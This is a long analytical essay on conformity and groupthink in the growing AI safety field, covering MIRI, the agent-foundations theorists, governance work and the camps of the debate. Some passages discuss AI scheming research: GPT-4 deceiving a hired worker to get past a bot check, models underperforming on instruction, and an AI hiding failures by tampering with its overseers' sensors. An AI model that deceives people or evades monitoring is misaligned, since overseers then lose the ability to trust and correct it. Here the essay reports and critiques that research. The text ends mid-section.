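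Philanthropists paid for the first institutes, and governments began to hire after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Government bodies account for none of the dataset's earliest events and 24% of its latest, but these events include summits, so the increase is only indirect evidence that there are more specialists. Britain's institute, with the alignment research it funds, accounts for about $159 million, so the camp depends much less on the old community's donors than it did.

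Lawyers, former officials and social scientists joined the field, along with some technical researchers who changed jobs. Frazier (2024) argued in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the range of professions and countries makes the community hard to dismiss as insular. Frazier is a law professor who directs a centre on law and AI risk, so he was partly describing his own colleagues.

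People from different professions can also hold the same opinions, especially if some of them came from the old community. When an alignment researcher becomes a governance specialist, the governance camp grows, but the field does not necessarily gain a new opinion. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, MIRI built a technical governance team, and the research organisation FAR.AI announced a governance division in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

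The camp did bring in new habits of work. Its members answer official consultations, draft legal text and write for readers who have never visited LessWrong. In 2024, for example, MIRI reported that its team had commented on draft guidance from America's standards agency and on a framework from four senators. The team also asks practical questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and has published an annotated draft treaty. Some of this work now has an academic venue. According to MIRI, the machine-learning conference ICML chose to host a second workshop on technical AI governance in 2026.

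In two respects, governance work exposes people to more outside criticism than the old forums did. A draft treaty, unlike a general warning, gives critics specific wording to object to. The officials who read it also have no friendship with the author to protect.

The same audience also pressures people to sound moderate. In the discussion of the 2024 interviews, one participant worried that some people warned policymakers about AI-made bioweapons even when they thought loss of control was more likely, because loss of control sounds like science fiction. The participant thought fear of looking silly kept people quiet. This is the self-censorship that Janis listed as a symptom of groupthink, though here people want the approval of legislative staff. They may lose access to officials if they overstate the danger, or mislead them if they understate it.

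### Why specialists keep away from protests

Protest is hard to combine with this kind of work. Civil servants generally have to stay neutral in public, and American charities may do only limited lobbying, which MIRI (2024) cites as a constraint on its own policy work. Think-tank researchers who want access to officials also have reason to avoid rallies, where they may be photographed with someone else's placard. One reader of the 2024 interviews admitted to cringing at PauseAI's protests for fear of being associated with them. A PauseAI member replied that the protesters had only worn shirts, handed out leaflets, given speeches and chanted.

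Some specialists also disagree with the campaigners' demand. Many objected to the pause letter in 2023, when their careers depended less on governments than they do now. Disagreement therefore partly explains why they keep their distance from protest, but it is impossible to tell how much from their incentives alone.

MIRI is hard to classify because it both drafts agreements, as a think tank would, and campaigns for a halt. Its members share the governance camp with people who write company standards on the assumption that development will continue, so the camp's range of aims is very wide, possibly the widest of the four. People in the camp also work for employers that set different limits on what they can do. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one also dropped "safety" from its name. An employee who considers loss of control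 the main danger can keep working on it under the new name, but the government decides the institute's purpose.

Governance specialists also disagree about whose questions deserve an answer. In the comments on a MIRI newsletter (2024), one reader wanted MIRI to put policymakers first, because they raise doubts that LessWrong's regulars do not. Another wanted MIRI to answer informed sceptics, and guessed that one persistent critic had spent about a hundred times as much effort on MIRI's arguments as MIRI had on his. Officials ask new questions, but few can find a flaw in a technical argument, so a governance specialist who speaks mainly to them may leave the LessWrong circle and still avoid the people best able to refute its views.

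### What agent foundations asks

Agent foundations has no such audience. Abram Demski, a long-standing member of MIRI's team, works mainly on "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties (Demski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

If an AI hands its work to a cleverer version of itself, it cannot predict the new version's choices in detail. It has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as an understanding of the new version's goals. Humans who build an AI cleverer than themselves are in the same position.

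A little logic shows how hard this can get. Let the AI take an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and let its successor follow the same rule. To trust the successor about a given action, the AI must prove in T:

*if T proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe*

Löb's theorem (1955) implies that T can prove this sentence only if T also proves outright that the action is safe. The AI can therefore prove its successor's actions safe only when it could have done so by itself, and it has no general reason to trust the successor. A successor that reasons in a weaker system avoids this problem, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

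Although today's language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems, agent-foundations researchers study idealised agents that do, because they expect the problem of trusting an unpredictable mind to arise however the mind works. They also doubt that experiments on today's models can settle it. Soares, MIRI's president, expects AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities become general and grow quickly, its good behaviour does not generalise as well, and many of the properties that kept it safe break. A method that worked on every earlier model could then fail on the first model after the turn.

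If such a failure is catastrophic, nobody gets to learn from it. Even a smaller failure may go unrepaired, because an AI that can tamper with its overseers' sensors may hide it from engineers. This is the best reason for wanting theory in advance. But it depends on the jump being sharp, and researchers who expect gradual progress think they will see most of the problems in milder form first.

### MIRI changes its mission

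MIRI had changed course several times before it gave up on agent foundations. Its own account gives roughly this sequence:

| Period | Main effort |
| --- | --- |
| From 2000 | Build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| From about 2003 | Study how to make such AI safe, after Yudkowsky decided the assumption was wrong |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
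| From 2013 | Agent foundations |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research |
| 2021 and 2022 | Look for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. According to MIRI, its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's *Time* article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

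In a footnote to the announcement, one MIRI contributor argued that MIRI's strength was research, and that technical arguments aimed at company leaders and government scientists would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. MIRI went ahead with the change anyway. Its researchers also disagreed about timing. In a poll of most of them in autumn 2023, the median expectation was human-level AI in nine years, but one researcher expected it to take 52. Groups affected by groupthink do not usually publish their disagreements, so this counts against the view that everybody at MIRI thought alike.

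The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided against both.

MIRI still had money. MIRI (2025) put its annual spending at $5.4 million to $7.7 million from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. By then it had about seven people in communications and was doing only a little alignment research. Its new work includes a news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. The aim, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), is to reach readers who don't yet worry about long-term risks.

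The new mission attracted new donors. About 350 people gave to the 2025 fundraiser, 195 of them for the first time, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, then gave $10 million, the largest gift. MIRI's leaders hold much more radical views than most of the field, but MIRI still receives money from the field's main source of funding.

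One reader found the split hard to understand, because an organisation that wants a pause should also want to support the research the pause would allow time for. A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, but personally thought the work did more good than harm.

### Who carries the work on

Demski had been unemployed for just over a month when he wrote about leaving. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision about the team and then on applying for grants and jobs. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue with roughly the same research, and he asked readers to fund it through Patreon, a site for small monthly donations. A new network, AFFINE, tried to raise money for several former members of the team but got little.

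Some people thought the split could help the research. One person involved in AFFINE had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking to the team decided that researchers would be better off with a home of their own than inside an organisation that had lost hope in their work. Another reader pointed out that donors who dislike MIRI's politics could now support the theoretical research.

Agent foundations research has since continued in several small programs and organizations. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited about 35 people to a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series. Iliad also runs a mathematical alignment conference for more than 100 people, where agent foundations is one topic among many. A fellow at Dovetail, a research fellowship, is trying to work out which agents must contain a model of the world. Dellago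 and others are starting AIXI Labs, named after a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power.

Some neighbouring work has university backing. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that studies decision and game theory for machines. Broad strategic thinking, the other part of the old core, lost its best-known home when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. It continues at places such as Forethought, a non-profit whose *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and the governance of space.

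Recruits to agent foundations need to know an unusual amount of mathematics and tolerate insecure pay. John Wentworth, an independent theorist, wants people with roughly the technical range of a postdoctoral physicist. A physics doctoral student replied that they fitted the description and would happily work as an underpaid assistant. The student said the only way in they could find was a general mentoring programme, where they expected to end up doing the kind of research Wentworth dislikes.

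### Contact with evidence

Critics think agent foundations is likely to produce elegant mathematics that nobody can use, because theorists who never have to make anything work can go wrong for years without finding out. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* made a similar argument against a neighbouring project, Christiano's attempt to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. It argued that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks, so progress in aligning it would probably come the same way.

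Demski's insider account gives this criticism some support. MIRI kept part of its research secret for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. Demski thought the secrecy deprived researchers of feedback and slowed them down. There was always an idea that "something would happen" if they found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. He now wants to work openly, hold some of his research calls in public and perhaps write academic papers.

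The most combative reply was Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice spends months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his grant. Funders can measure Bob's results but not whether they matter, so over time the field fills with researchers like Bob, without anyone having to apply pressure.

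The argument explains how a whole field could drift towards easy problems, though Wentworth admits that those might be the right ones. But if tangible results are a poor measure of progress, agent-foundations researchers can't treat a lack of results as good evidence of failure, which leaves them no good way to discover that they are failing. One researcher objected that Alice had stopped at the first obstacle and that nobody had shown her problem to be hopeless.

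Wentworth had the more useful exchange with Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. Gao argued that work that looks superficial can turn out to be the first step. He recalled that experts once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that didn't address true intelligence, and that academics had largely ignored some of the papers that later mattered most. Wentworth answered that the test was whether a result would still hold after everything else about AI had changed. When Gao proposed interpretability, Wentworth agreed that with about ten times more time it might plausibly handle the core problems.

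Researchers can also check some theoretical claims. Wentworth's own work is based on the hypothesis that different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts, and one habitual critic of agent foundations made an exception for this work because experiments on current models seemed to support the hypothesis. Another reader replied that finding similar concepts in today's networks is far from having a method for controlling a more advanced one. Theorists can reasonably say that someone should prepare for problems that experiments may not reveal in time, but they have found it much harder to show that their own theories are the right preparation.

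### How independent the theorists are

Vanessa Kosoy, an agent-foundations researcher whom MIRI once supported, thinks the older group did conform. She accused MIRI of "echo-chamberism", of giving its founders' ideas too much weight, and of neglecting earlier research out of hubris. She also thought that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach like MIRI's was doomed. When MIRI announced its new mission, one commenter had predicted that it would probably fail in politics and succeed in discouraging technical research.

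If Kosoy is right, the camp declined partly because researchers deferred to people they trusted who had given up on its line of research. Deference had probably helped the camp grow, too. Two founders sponsored the MIRI team, and it lost its place when they changed their minds. This is close to Janis's condition of directive leadership, even though the team's members were free to disagree and evidently did.

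The agent-foundations researchers who kept going after 2024 rejected their founders' judgement, and several lost a salary, a test few others in the field have faced. MIRI's leaders had abandoned the research partly because they thought time was too short. In 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel, who helps run Iliad, wrote that superintelligence might plausibly arrive by Christmas, but took short timelines as a reason to train more people quickly. Topics at the Carnegie Mellon meetings range from causality to rival theories of rational choice, and the organisers joke about how endlessly people argue over those theories.

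Nearly everyone at those meetings nevertheless accepts that alignment needs deep theory, and someone who stopped believing it would have little reason to attend. Wentworth wants to go further and have physicists who join the field form a community mostly apart from it, so that they don't pick up its preference for easy problems. This would protect them from one source of conformity but create another, insulation from outsiders, which is on Janis's list. Gietelink Oldenziel, whose conference Wentworth had praised, answered with a parody about a researcher who finds it easier to dismiss people than to read their work. He also warned that rationalists' contempt for mainstream work was hardening as their influence declined.

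So the camp is independent of the companies and increasingly of MIRI, but its members give one another little reason to doubt that theory is necessary. Its dissent would also barely affect a measure of the field's diversity. If a fraction *p* of people hold a view *d* points from everyone else's, they add *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the total variance. Eight people out of 1,100 who are 60 points from the rest add about 26, compared with 900 if the field were split into equal halves 60 points apart. A survey's results would therefore hardly change if all eight came to agree with everyone else, even if the eight had been right.

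## Four accounts of what growth did to conformity

The histories of the four camps don't show whether people in the field conform less than they did in 2022. Members of a camp may quarrel with outsiders but rarely question one another, or they may look united in public but argue in private. Growth may have split one community into several, widened the range of opinion everywhere, left an insular core in place, or merely exposed disagreements that already existed. People in the field have argued for versions of all four accounts, but mostly in blog posts and comments, so for now these are hypotheses.

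### One community became several

Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 reply on LessWrong, called this framing counterproductive and proposed another. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence later, once someone can do it safely. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues.

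The two plans are compatible. Someone who has little hope of a treaty can still be glad that others are seeking one, and someone who expects technical work to fail can still want it as a backup. Yet the post's author found many people on Plan 2 reluctant to say in public that Plan 1 would be good. The explanation relies on three types of people:

- Alignment pessimists expect a race to superintelligence to end in catastrophe, so they work on Plan 1. The author is one of them.
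- Sincere Plan 2 workers ("Type 2" in the post) want to help humanity. They think a modest safety effort may be enough, or at least that it is easier to achieve than an international slowdown.
- Status-seekers ("Type 3") have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. If someone asks them to support Plan 1, they find a reason not to.

Sincere workers often belong to the same communities as status-seekers. They pick up the same reluctance through conformity and what the author calls "belief osmosis", without anyone having to threaten them. The author admits that the types blend into one another, and describes the outcome as one cluster of people on Plan 2 and a rougher cluster of pessimists. The author also warns that asking people which side they are on will drive sincere workers closer to the status-seekers.

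Growth would make this kind of clustering easier. When the field had a few hundred people, anyone who wanted to talk about alignment had to talk to some people who disagreed with them. Now a company researcher or a campaigner can spend a whole week talking only to people who share their strategy. Some people also leave when they disagree with their group's direction. One Effective Altruism Forum member who shared Tegmark's post there no longer identified as an effective altruist because most of the movement's money and influence seemed to be behind racing.

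The weak point of this account is its description of status-seekers, which comes from an opponent. The post gives no test for telling a status-seeker from a sincere person. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed ten biases that might draw people to Plan 2, including a wish for wealth, a wish to feel important and a fear of looking weird in front of friends. But the same commenter had also taken people through the full argument that alignment is hard, and some understood every step yet still rejected a few. They doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, or thought that a moderately capable AI could learn to accept correction. Others may fear that a long pause would become unstable. Another reader replied that people who say safe superintelligence is feasible but won't defend the claim against strong critics do not have a respectable position.

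Clusters can also form without conformity, because people may choose colleagues who already agree with them rather than drift towards their colleagues' views after they arrive. Sorting of this kind moves variance from within camps to between them and leaves the total unchanged, while drift reduces the total. Suppose opinions in a camp have a variance of 225, and everyone then moves a third of the way towards the camp's average. The average stays the same, but each person's distance from it shrinks to two-thirds of its original size, so the variance falls to four-ninths of 225, which is 100.

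To tell whether joining a camp changes people's views (drift) or people join camps they already agree with (sorting), researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined, because newcomers also change the overall mix of views. The closest evidence is occasional recollections, such as that of a Google employee who liked advertising more after being hired and less after leaving.

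Reports of pressure inside the companies conflict. Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark that they would have signed a 2025 statement against superintelligence if they had not feared it would hurt their career. In the comments, an OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement encouraged colleagues who wanted to sign it to do so, and believed they would suffer no harm. The employee said they knew of no pushback against colleagues who had backed a Californian AI safety bill. Both people may be describing their own workplaces correctly. But fear affects conformity more than actual punishment does, because people who expect trouble keep quiet whether or not it would come.

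### Opinion widened everywhere

Many of the people who answered Tegmark's question refused to pick a side. One wanted to try for global coordination while investing in safety in case coordination failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Another had once wanted to build advanced AI before someone evil did, but abandoned that view after realising how hard alignment was. This person now supported attempts to stop the race while working on how people might survive if those attempts failed. A third thought one side was right that humanity is not ready for superintelligence, and the other was right that competition makes stopping extremely hard.

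Perhaps growth produced more people like these. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A student willing to join despite that suspicion was probably convinced by the whole argument about extinction. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so a student can join because the problems are interesting and the jobs are good. This would explain why most recent safety papers come from authors with no visible tie to the old organisations. If this account is right, newcomers will disagree with one another about nearly everything except their methods.

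*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* describes a middle camp, the "worriers", and offers a guess that it includes most people working on the safety of advanced AI. Worriers' estimates of the chance of doom run from below 0.1% to above 90%. Some think that pushing ahead with AI research is the only way to develop the tools alignment will need, while others call this reckless.

But "worriers" is such a broad category that its members would almost inevitably give a wide range of answers. The range also depends only on the two most extreme answers, so it would be the same even if 98% of worriers gave identical ones.

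Proposals that cross the camps' boundaries are more persuasive. In August 2026 Rodriguez and Cox introduced *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway growth in AI's abilities, spend a decade cautiously solving alignment, and reach superintelligence in 2040. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* names Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the technical safety group Redwood Research, among the people behind it.

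Plan A calls for a long slowdown, as pause campaigners do, and a treaty that governance specialists would have to draft. It then relies on the kind of technical research that company researchers favour. One reader saw little difference between Plan A and the shutdown that MIRI wants, except in what each side would aim for once the race was under control. If that reader is right, supposed opponents may disagree less about the next ten years than their labels suggest.

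People also rejected an earlier pair of labels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had divided the field into "Orthodox" and "Reform" wings, the first closer to Yudkowsky and the second to mainstream machine learning. One reader checked Aaronson's lists and agreed with six statements on one side and two on the other. *Benefits & Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing* predicted that insiders would also agree with statements on both sides and conclude that two camps were an oversimplification.

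This weakens the idea that growth widened opinion, since people may already have held mixed views under the old labels. The comments are also a poor sample, because people who fit a label neatly have less reason to write in. Authors with no tie to the old organisations may have varied opinions about strategy, or none, but they seldom take part in the arguments that shape it.

### The core stayed insular

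Growth at the edges of the field would change little if the same people still chose whom to fund, train and hire, and Transformer argues that something like this has happened. Since January 2024 Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, and a close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of new researchers' training. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired from the AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism.

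These people mostly live in a few cities and often share buildings. Transformer concludes that this creates a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth" and a few ideas can dominate the field's priorities.

The circle stays much the same because hiring acquaintances is efficient. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for the research group Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than "literally a random person from the internet". The pace of AI development also discourages outside review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take three months, which is like three years at the pace of the most advanced AI. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone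 they wanted to talk to.

Applications to MATS, a leading training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A programme that rejects nearly everyone can end up choosing applicants who think as its mentors do, even if nobody intends to, so opinion in the field may not have widened even though many more kinds of people want to join. One effective altruist has described a loop in which people who already feel that AI is urgent join the field, become senior, set the research agenda and make the grants, and newcomers adopt their outlook. When a reader objected that this did not fit the wider community, which also worries about war and inequality, the writer agreed and limited the claim to effective altruists in AI safety.

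Some people who made it into the field say they were unwelcome. One commenter on an opinion piece in Transformer wrote that newcomers who don't subscribe to "doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another agreed that outsiders take the courses, volunteer, finally get hired and then find the culture closed to them. Two anonymous comments can't show how often this happens, but they describe direct pressure on dissenters, which is one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink and which the hiring figures don't measure.

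The most detailed case that the field is insular concerns research on "scheming", which means an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its makers do not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words as humans do.

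Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had begun as an enthusiast, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed trainers unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated demands for an orange. This fitted well with a less exciting explanation, that Nim signed more or less at random until it got what it wanted. The funding collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

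Summerfield and colleagues saw four similar faults in research on scheming:

- Researchers relied on anecdotes. In a famous story GPT-4 deceived a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but the researcher had suggested the website for hiring the worker and did the browsing.
- Studies lacked proper controls. Models that had been told to underperform did so, which may only show that they follow instructions.
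- Researchers had no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. A model that wavered between two desserts after conflicting instructions would worry nobody, but a model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down makes headlines.
- Authors described models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm, in words that assume a human-like mind.

They partly blamed the community. They said a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers, and that all of them belonged to a tight-knit group that expected superintelligence soon. They warned that this created an "ever-present risk" of groupthink, but they did not count the authors or measure the overlap. They also said that scheming was possible, that their criticisms did not apply to every paper, and that some researchers already used good controls.

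One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that controls are essential for a study of how often models misbehave, but thought they matter less when testers are only looking for any failure at all, since a single failure refutes the claim that a model always behaves. The researcher firmly rejected the criticism about language, arguing that if a model plays a character that has aims, then words about aims are the right ones. The researcher also suggested that the early ape studies may have been closer to the truth than their critics allow.

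This exchange supports both sides. The faults are the kind a group of friends might overlook in one another's work. But Summerfield and colleagues work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to the field by any reasonable definition and did not exist before 2023. Growth had created an institution from which people could criticise the core, and someone from the core answered them politely, unlike the groups Janis studied, which did not treat their critics this way.

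Other doubts have come from people closer to the centre of the field. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* concludes that only "flimsy arguments" supported a premise its author had long accepted, that larger language models would develop hidden, stable goals of their own. The post asks readers to compare how probable the evidence that convinced them would be if the premise were true and if it were false. If the two probabilities are equal, the evidence should not change their belief, no matter how many colleagues cite it. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a change of position that came after its author noticed no sign of scheming in such models' written reasoning in ordinary training. Both posts show that insiders can revise a basic belief in public, and the first also suggests that some of them had adopted it by deferring to people they trusted.

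Dense friendships do not prove conformity either, since people can be close and still disagree. Friends in different camps may be the only people who can still argue with each other frankly. People may also share a premise because it is true. The case for an insular core therefore needs evidence that people would keep believing the shared premises if the reasons for them failed, not just evidence of who funds, employs and dates whom.

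### The quarrels are older than the growth

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents that debate as the prelude to a later one with Christiano over "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. In 2018 Christiano had argued for a slow takeoff, in which weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives, so that AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further off. MIRI (2021) published the debate with Christiano in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

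In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that there might be no clear warning, and that much alignment research avoided the hard problems. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before the first attempt that had to succeed. He called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" about how alien AI minds would be, and saw no particular reason to defer to him about what a successful plan would look like.

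These two positions resemble today's camps. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* calls their followers "Prosers", who trust experiments and expect gradual progress, and "Poets", who trust theory and expect sudden jumps. It places most company safety teams among the Prosers and most of MIRI and agent foundations among the Poets. On this account, the two sides existed before the field grew, and growth gave them more people and an audience.

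The sides also shared a good deal of their reasoning. According to the same review, Christiano had modelled AI progress with an equation in which the rate of progress equals the square of the current level *x*. Add a constant *k* for how well AI improves itself:

rate of progress = *k* × *x*²

The level then rises smoothly but becomes infinite after a time of 1/(*kx*). The reviewer, who leans towards the Poets, suggested that AI designed for self-improvement might start on a lower curve and later overtake the old one. If its *k* is ten times larger, the level does not jump when it overtakes, but progress becomes ten times faster and the time remaining falls to a tenth. Changing a single number therefore turns a gradual model into a fairly sudden one. Another reader wondered why the dispute mattered so much, since both men thought AI companies should be far more careful and differed mainly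 about what the world would look like shortly before the end.

The two men also managed to agree on a bet, which *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event at least twice the probability Christiano had, and one bit is a factor of two. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. One commenter thought the result did not yet meet the bet's terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another had lost track of what the two men disagreed about.

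Their estimates of catastrophe are very far apart. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at roughly 10% and agreed that many people who worry about AI would go higher. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* puts the estimates of MIRI's leaders above 90%, and those of almost everyone else who has thought seriously about the question, including veterans such as Christiano, well below that. So a field of a few hundred people tolerated a very large disagreement when the people disagreeing were eminent enough.

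Less eminent people found it harder to disagree publicly. One reader of Christiano's list had privately written a similar one when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and was happy that they overlapped so much. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky replied. He asked whether people had feared the reaction to their disagreement until Christiano voiced it, and suspected that the same fear had kept pessimists quiet until Yudkowsky himself announced that everyone was going to die. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's own posts were partly responsible, because most people had concluded from them that they should keep quiet unless they were someone like Christiano.

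If so, bringing old disagreements into the open was a large change in itself. People who see others dissent have less to fear from dissenting, so conformity can fall even if nobody's private opinion changes.

The old dispute also only partly fits the present camps. It concerned how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment would be, and it has no obvious place for governance specialists or for campaigners from unions and climate groups. Yudkowsky objected even to being called a Poet, because he does not believe theory will solve the problem either. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before it tries again. Some people have also changed course. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* is by someone who spent about three and a half years on technical alignment before turning to the campaign for an international halt.

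### What each account predicts

More than one of these accounts could be true, since an old quarrel could harden into separate communities while every side kept the same donors. But they predict different changes between the field before 2022 and the field now. "Basic premises" here include the beliefs that superintelligence could arrive soon and that it could permanently disempower humanity.

| Account | Spread within camps | Spread between camps | Movement between camps | Agreement on basic premises |
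| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One community became several | Falls | Rises | Rare, and people's opinions shift after they move | Stays strong inside each camp and weakens across the field |
| Opinion widened everywhere | Rises | Changes little | Common, and many people belong to no camp or to two | Weakens everywhere, including inside camps |
| The core stayed insular | Stays narrow among well-connected people, wide only at the edges | Rises on strategy, but hardly at all on premises | Common, as people change jobs and keep their premises | Stays strong among well-connected people in every camp |
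| The quarrels are older than the growth | Changes little, though people voice more of it | Was already wide, and changes little | Rare among veterans, who stay on their old side | Stays about as partial as it was before 2022 |

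## Whether a field divided into camps makes fewer shared errors

Growth may have split one close community into several. If closeness caused the old community's mistakes, the split should have helped. Janis's theory suggests that it did cause them, because the theory treats cohesion as a necessary condition of groupthink, but the evidence that cohesion harms decisions is weak. Separate groups can also make the same mistake, or learn so little from one another that the field gains nothing from their disagreement.

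### What experiments found about cohesion

Few researchers have tested Janis's theory of groupthink. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, or about one a year. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes an early experiment in which Matie Flowers gave teams of students a personnel problem at a school. To vary cohesion, Flowers formed some teams from people who knew one another and others from strangers. Flowers also trained each leader either to press for a preferred solution or to stay open to suggestions. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but the experiment did not support the idea that cohesion was critical.

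Two later experiments contradicted Janis more directly. In one, members of less cohesive teams withheld more information than members of cohesive ones. In the other, members of more cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more. Perhaps people find it easier to contradict a friend than a stranger, which would fit Janis's own remark that people who feel accepted conform less outwardly. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of the theory. According to Aldag, two were supported, and seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

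Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the results of many tests and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. Cohesive groups decided worse when they had a directive leader and as they got larger. The harm was greater in studies that defined cohesion as members liking one another than in those that defined it as commitment to the task or pride in the group. But Turner and Pratkanis concluded that liking had made little difference in the experiments. Both conclusions may be right, because a combined analysis can detect an effect that single experiments are too small to show. If so, the effect is probably modest.

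A few results support Janis. Callaway and Esser (1984) found that groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, and that very cohesive groups without good procedures tended to make the worst. But they redrew their categories of cohesion after the experiment, which makes a pattern easier to find. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, produced poor decisions by giving groups a label and threatening their members' self-esteem. That result may also apply to AI safety, which has split into named camps whose members call one another liars.

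None of this rules out that close communities are prone to groupthink. The laboratory studies used students with invented problems, and no study tested the whole theory. Most of the case studies started from a famous disaster and looked for groupthink in it, without checking whether good decisions looked any different. Directive leadership has the most consistent support of Janis's conditions, but Aldag and Fuller point out that this is almost true by definition, because a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them.

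If directive leaders and personal liking cause most of the harm, dividing the field may not remove either. Friends often end up in the same camp. An organisation's founders can end a line of research there, as MIRI's did, even though nobody could have ended a discussion across the whole field in 2022.

### The same disagreement, arranged in two ways

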